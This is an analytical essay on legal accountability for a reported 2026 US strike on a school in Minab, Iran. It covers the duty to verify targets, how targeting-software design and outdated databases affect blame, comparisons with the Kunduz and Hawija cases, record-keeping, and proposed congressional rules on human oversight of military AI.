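Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. When Britain joined the treaty in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. More checking is therefore feasible for a building that has been on a target list for years than for a launcher about to fire. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as customary law,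 which binds all states.

If attackers are unsure whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a school or a house, is serving the enemy's military effort, Article 52 requires them to presume that it isn't. The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained this presumption, but the 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military.

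Courts judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time. In the classic case, the German general Lothar Rendulic had much of northern Norway burned in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real from the information he had. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia added a condition in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making *reasonable use* of the available information. Under that test, a commander who leaves a relevant report unread can't simply plead ignorance of it.

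### How software changes what is reasonable

Better tools make more checks feasible. A staff that can compare old and new satellite images of every prepared target in a few hours will find it hard to justify skipping that comparison. According to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the duty to verify applies to the whole targeting process, including the stages at which software classifies objects. On that reading, checking only the final recommendation would not be enough.

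More stored information also makes it less clear what "available" means. The analyst's 2019 note about the changes at Minab was in an American intelligence tool, but reportedly never reached the commanders. It would be unfair to blame a commander for not reading a note that no search would have found. The United States itself is harder to excuse, because its agencies had not connected the tool to the target database.

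Software can also lower the standard in practice by hiding reasons for doubt. The presumption of civilian use only helps if someone doubts that the target is military. A screen that labels a building "naval headquarters" without a date gives the commander no reason to doubt it, and makes a mistaken belief look reasonable afterwards. A less informative display could therefore protect the commander from blame while putting civilians at greater risk. The best legal answer is probably the duty of "constant care" in article 57, which applies throughout planning and gives lawyers grounds to ask why the armed forces chose a display that omitted the age of the evidence.

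The same problem affects the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) warns that decision-support software may reduce this judgement to a calculation. One existing example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a threshold of expected civilian deaths that armed forces use in approving strikes. If the database lists a school as a naval building, the software may estimate that no civilians will die, and the strike would then pass any threshold.

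### An unlawful strike, a war crime and a neglected duty

Just Security separates three possible findings about the Minab strike that public debate often confuses: that it was unlawful, that it was a war crime, and that someone was derelict in their duty. Each finding has a different mental requirement, so one can be true without the others.

The strike can be unlawful even if nobody meant any harm. Attacks may be directed only at military objectives, and a working school is not one. On a strict reading of this rule, an honest mistake may reduce a person's blame but does not make the attack lawful. The United States takes a more lenient position, accepting an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. The disagreement matters less at Minab than it might elsewhere, because a belief is hard to call reasonable if nobody checked it against recent evidence.

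Failing to verify the target would be a separate violation. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the duty to do "everything feasible" with using years-old data on a fixed site whose change of use was visible in public satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, also says the attack appears to have broken the rules that protect civilians and civilian objects.

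The military has offered little public defence on this point. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper told Congress the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Even if that description is right, nearby missiles do not make a school a lawful target. The base would matter more if the missiles that struck the school had been aimed at the base and missed, but they seem to have hit their intended target.

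Just Security also questions the later missiles. It reports that three hit the compound, and that the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. It could be a further failure of care if officers had preset all three launches with no chance to reassess, or if they knew what the first had hit. Only the military's records can show whether either was the case.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to *intentionally* direct attacks against civilian objects, and a conviction normally requires both intent and knowledge. According to Boothby and Just Security, a genuine mistake about the building would not meet that standard. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the court, so a prosecution there is unlikely in any case.

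The third finding, dereliction of duty, is an offence under article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but would not have to prove intent to hit a school. Just Security considers this the most realistic route to individual punishment, provided investigators can tie the failure to update the data to a particular person.

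In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people by Hathaway and Khan's count. US Central Command found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they had not known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received disciplinary or administrative measures, and none faced criminal charges.

### Whether recklessness is enough

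The main legal dispute is about people who did not know the building was a school but ignored a serious risk that it might be. Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the attack may still be criminal if recklessness led to it. The Galić judgment supports this argument, as it held that a "wilful" attack on civilians can include a reckless one but not a negligent one. The wording of the Rome Statute is less favourable. Hathaway and Khan propose reforms that would establish legal responsibility for recklessness, which suggests that they consider the present law inadequate.

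In September 2026 a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. Lawyers who reviewed its report were not persuaded by the reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects it in the title, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, doubts that this law can give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack. That is a fair warning, because whether an attack was lawful often depends on what a few officers knew, and outsiders rarely have evidence of that.

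The reported warnings in the target databases are the most important evidence on this point. According to Just Security, commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' acts unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. CNN's sources said senior commanders did bypass warnings, but these were general warnings that some entries on Iranian targets might be wrong, not that this building was a school. If the reports are accurate, they considerably strengthen a case for negligence and give some support to one for recklessness, but they don't show intent.

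### Six parties and their excuses

Information passed through several hands before it reached the commander, and each party can point to another.

| Party | What it controlled | Whom it can blame | The likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | The building's military code | Colleagues who reviewed it later | Reviewers relied on the code |
| Database owner | Warnings and links to other tools | Commanders who bypassed the warnings | A known doubt never reached the database |
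| Software company | What the screen displayed | The agency that supplied the data | The screen could have shown the data's age |
| Target staff | The file on each target | The agency's code, or a deadline | They had to check the code, not copy it |
| Military lawyer | The legal review | Staff who supplied the facts | A lawyer can ask how old the facts are |
| Commander | The deadline and the approval | Everyone who cleared the target earlier | The commander decided how much checking to allow |

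In the US case, the Defense Intelligence Agency employs the analysts and owns the main database, so it can't use one role to excuse the other. Palantir's statement about the underlying data does not cover the screen's design. But if the Pentagon specified a display without dates, much of the blame for that design would shift back to the Pentagon.

Several of these excuses can be true at once. If each reviewer assumes that the previous one checked the facts, six approvals may rest on one real check made years earlier. Just Security attributes the lawyers' failure to catch the error to the system rather than to individuals, because a legal review based on the old code could not have revealed it. But it also says that target staff, lawyers and commanders all share the duty to verify, whatever the agency told them.

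The United States is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, however its officials divide the blame. One person's fault doesn't cancel another's. Punishment is very uneven, because article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice applies only to service members. A civilian analyst who never updated an entry would probably face workplace discipline at most. US courts give military contractors considerable protection from lawsuits when they built what the government ordered, and generally bar claims arising from combat.

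After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer, reprimanded six others and commended another who had raised doubts. This is a useful precedent because the agency that supplied the bad information disciplined its own staff. Commending an officer whose objection had not prevented the attack may also encourage other analysts to speak up.

### The Dutch strike on Hawija

The chain of responsibility is longer when the information comes from an ally. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s in the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, destroying much of the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019.

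A commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former Dutch justice minister, reported on the attack in January 2025. Planners had treated the area around the factory as industrial and expected no civilians at night, but displaced families were living there. The coalition's standard method for estimating civilian harm also did not model explosions of material stored inside a target, so the estimate left out the blast that killed the families.

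A Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters, known as the red card holder, could veto any strike by Dutch aircraft. But the Dutch depended heavily on American intelligence, which the commission criticised, and had limited access to the evidence behind it. That limited access weakened the veto as a safeguard, because an officer who can't examine the evidence for a strike can catch little beyond obvious breaches of the rules.

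AI had no reported role in the case, but the same thing could happen when allies share a targeting platform. A Dutch officer might see an American label and a confidence score without learning which sensor or informant produced them. Armed forces have good reasons to conceal their sources, but they could still tell an ally what kind of source it was, when it collected the information, and whether a second source was independent. A country could reserve its red card for strikes where it receives none of this information.

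The commission also found that the defence ministry had given parliament incorrect and incomplete information. Later in 2025 the ministry found video of the attack that it had said no longer existed.

### What a record has to hold

An inquiry can divide responsibility fairly only if it can reconstruct what each person knew. The record of a strike would need to include at least the following:

| Item in the record | What an inquiry could establish with it |
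|---|---|
| Source and collection date of each piece of evidence | Whether the evidence was out of date, and whether two reports had one origin |
| Version of the software and its models | Whether a known fault affected the result, and whether it recurs in a test |
| Stated confidence and the threshold in use | How much doubt the system reported |
| What each user saw and opened, with times | Whether a warning appeared, and whether anyone had time to read it |
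| Every change, with a name and a reason | Who reclassified a building or dismissed a warning |
| Approvals, objections and rejections | Who decided, on which version of the file, and over whose doubts |

The fourth item is the easiest to overlook, but investigators would need it to settle the dispute over the Minab warnings. If the system uses a language model, it also has to save the instructions it received and the answer it gave, because asking the same question again can produce a different answer.

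Storage is a minor obstacle. At an assumed 50 megabytes of text and still images per target, records for the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign would take 650 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Video would take far more. Secrecy is a harder problem, and so is trust, because officers may write less candidly if every note could appear at a court-martial. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, so that nobody involved in a strike can edit or lose its only record.

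Current rules require much less than this list. The Law of War Manual and an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the US military to report and investigate possible violations, as Just Security notes, but that duty doesn't guarantee that the evidence survives. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI call for "traceable" systems with auditable methods and data sources. NATO's 2021 principles also include traceability and clear human responsibility. These broad commitments don't specify which details a headquarters must keep for each target. The European Union's AI Act provides for automatic event logs in high-risk civilian systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but exempts military systems.

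The Minab investigation also shows that records are of limited use to the public if the military keeps them to itself. Stewart and Ali report that more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account in July 2026, and a plan to prevent a repeat. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was ongoing. But according to The New Arab, one of CNN's sources said officials had known within days how the mistake happened.

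### Fewer people to protect civilians

US military specialists in reducing civilian harm help commanders understand who lives near a target, assess reports of civilian deaths, and pass on the lessons. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that resources for this work have shrunk drastically since early 2025, although the policies formally remain in force. The administration also sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine. A defence official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* said Congress would first have to repeal the 2018 requirement for the centre.

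Officials involved in the Minab review listed staffing cuts among the causes of the strike, but Central Command disputes reports of cuts to its own civilian-protection staff. The cuts may help explain why nobody caught the original error in the final weeks before the strike, but they can't explain the error itself, because reviewers had been missing the fence since long before 2025.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, raised a different objection to the programme, telling the magazine that a system designed for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China, because the fighting would be far faster and larger in scale. His doubt is reasonable for checks made during a battle, but less convincing for fixed targets that planners have on file for years, as they did at Minab, because specialists can check those in peacetime.

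### Is human approval enough?

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Cooper has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. The military argues that this preserves what matters most, because a commander is trained, has legal authority, can refuse a recommendation and can go to prison. The law already applies to the commander, whichever software the staff used. Further restrictions could slow US forces down while their opponents accept none. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth has listed targeting among the areas in which AI gives an advantage.

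Critics answer that approval may be a formality. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They appear to have been speaking at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but cannot pass laws. The commission's witness list, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three researchers, among them Steven Feldstein. It includes no serving officer or software company, so members did not hear from the people who run these systems.

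Just Security asks how much time, information and independence a person needs for their approval to work as a safeguard. Someone who has to approve hundreds of recommendations by a deadline may have too little of all three, even without automation bias. Just Security also reports concern among non-governmental organisations that the pace of AI-enabled operations may prevent armed forces from taking all feasible precautions. That concern is strongest for planned campaigns, because commanders choose the date and the number of targets, while a crew facing an incoming missile can choose neither.

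The military is right that having a named approver establishes who is legally responsible, but approval is poor evidence that anyone verified the target. The Minab strike hit a school even though humans had approved it, presumably at several levels.

### Proposed rules

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI, parts of which entered the annual defence authorisation bill. Just Security compares the versions before the two chambers that July. The Senate text would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force by autonomous weapons and by AI used in targeting. It would also provide for training staff to question and override AI output, and for a repository of failures. The House text would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force,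 and require those systems to be auditable and traceable. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The chambers negotiate a single text, which normally comes to a vote in December or January.

Supporters of a statute point out that the executive branch can change its own directives. Tsotniashvili, quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), says that officials can waive, reinterpret or quietly revise them without asking Congress. A statute is harder to change, which is a problem if it turns out to require the wrong check.

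A bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would guard against a false detection in an image. It would have done little at Minab, where the obvious non-AI source was the official target database, which was wrong. A better rule would require a source that is independent of the recommendation and recent enough to reveal changes at the target.

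The repository of failures has a similar gap. If software correctly passes on an outdated database entry, a technician may record no failure. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require a report on technical errors, false positives and false negatives, and on any targeting decisions made without human confirmation. An error inherited from a database might not fit any of these categories unless Congress also asked about the input data.

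Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses. The bills give little guidance on what those records must contain, according to Just Security. None of the Senate bills addresses the pace of strikes or investigations after AI has contributed to civilian harm. The bills also focus on the decision to use force, but much of the decisive information enters the process earlier, when analysts develop the target.

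International talks have moved more slowly. Dorsey points out that discussions under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have covered only lethal autonomous weapons since 2013, so software that advises a person falls outside them. The UN General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in a December 2024 resolution and invited states to submit their views. About 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul that year. The Blueprint calls for human responsibility and covers decision support, but it isn't binding and China did not endorse it. Even a modest agreement among allies to attach a date and source type to every target they share would help the next red card holder more than another general commitment to human control.
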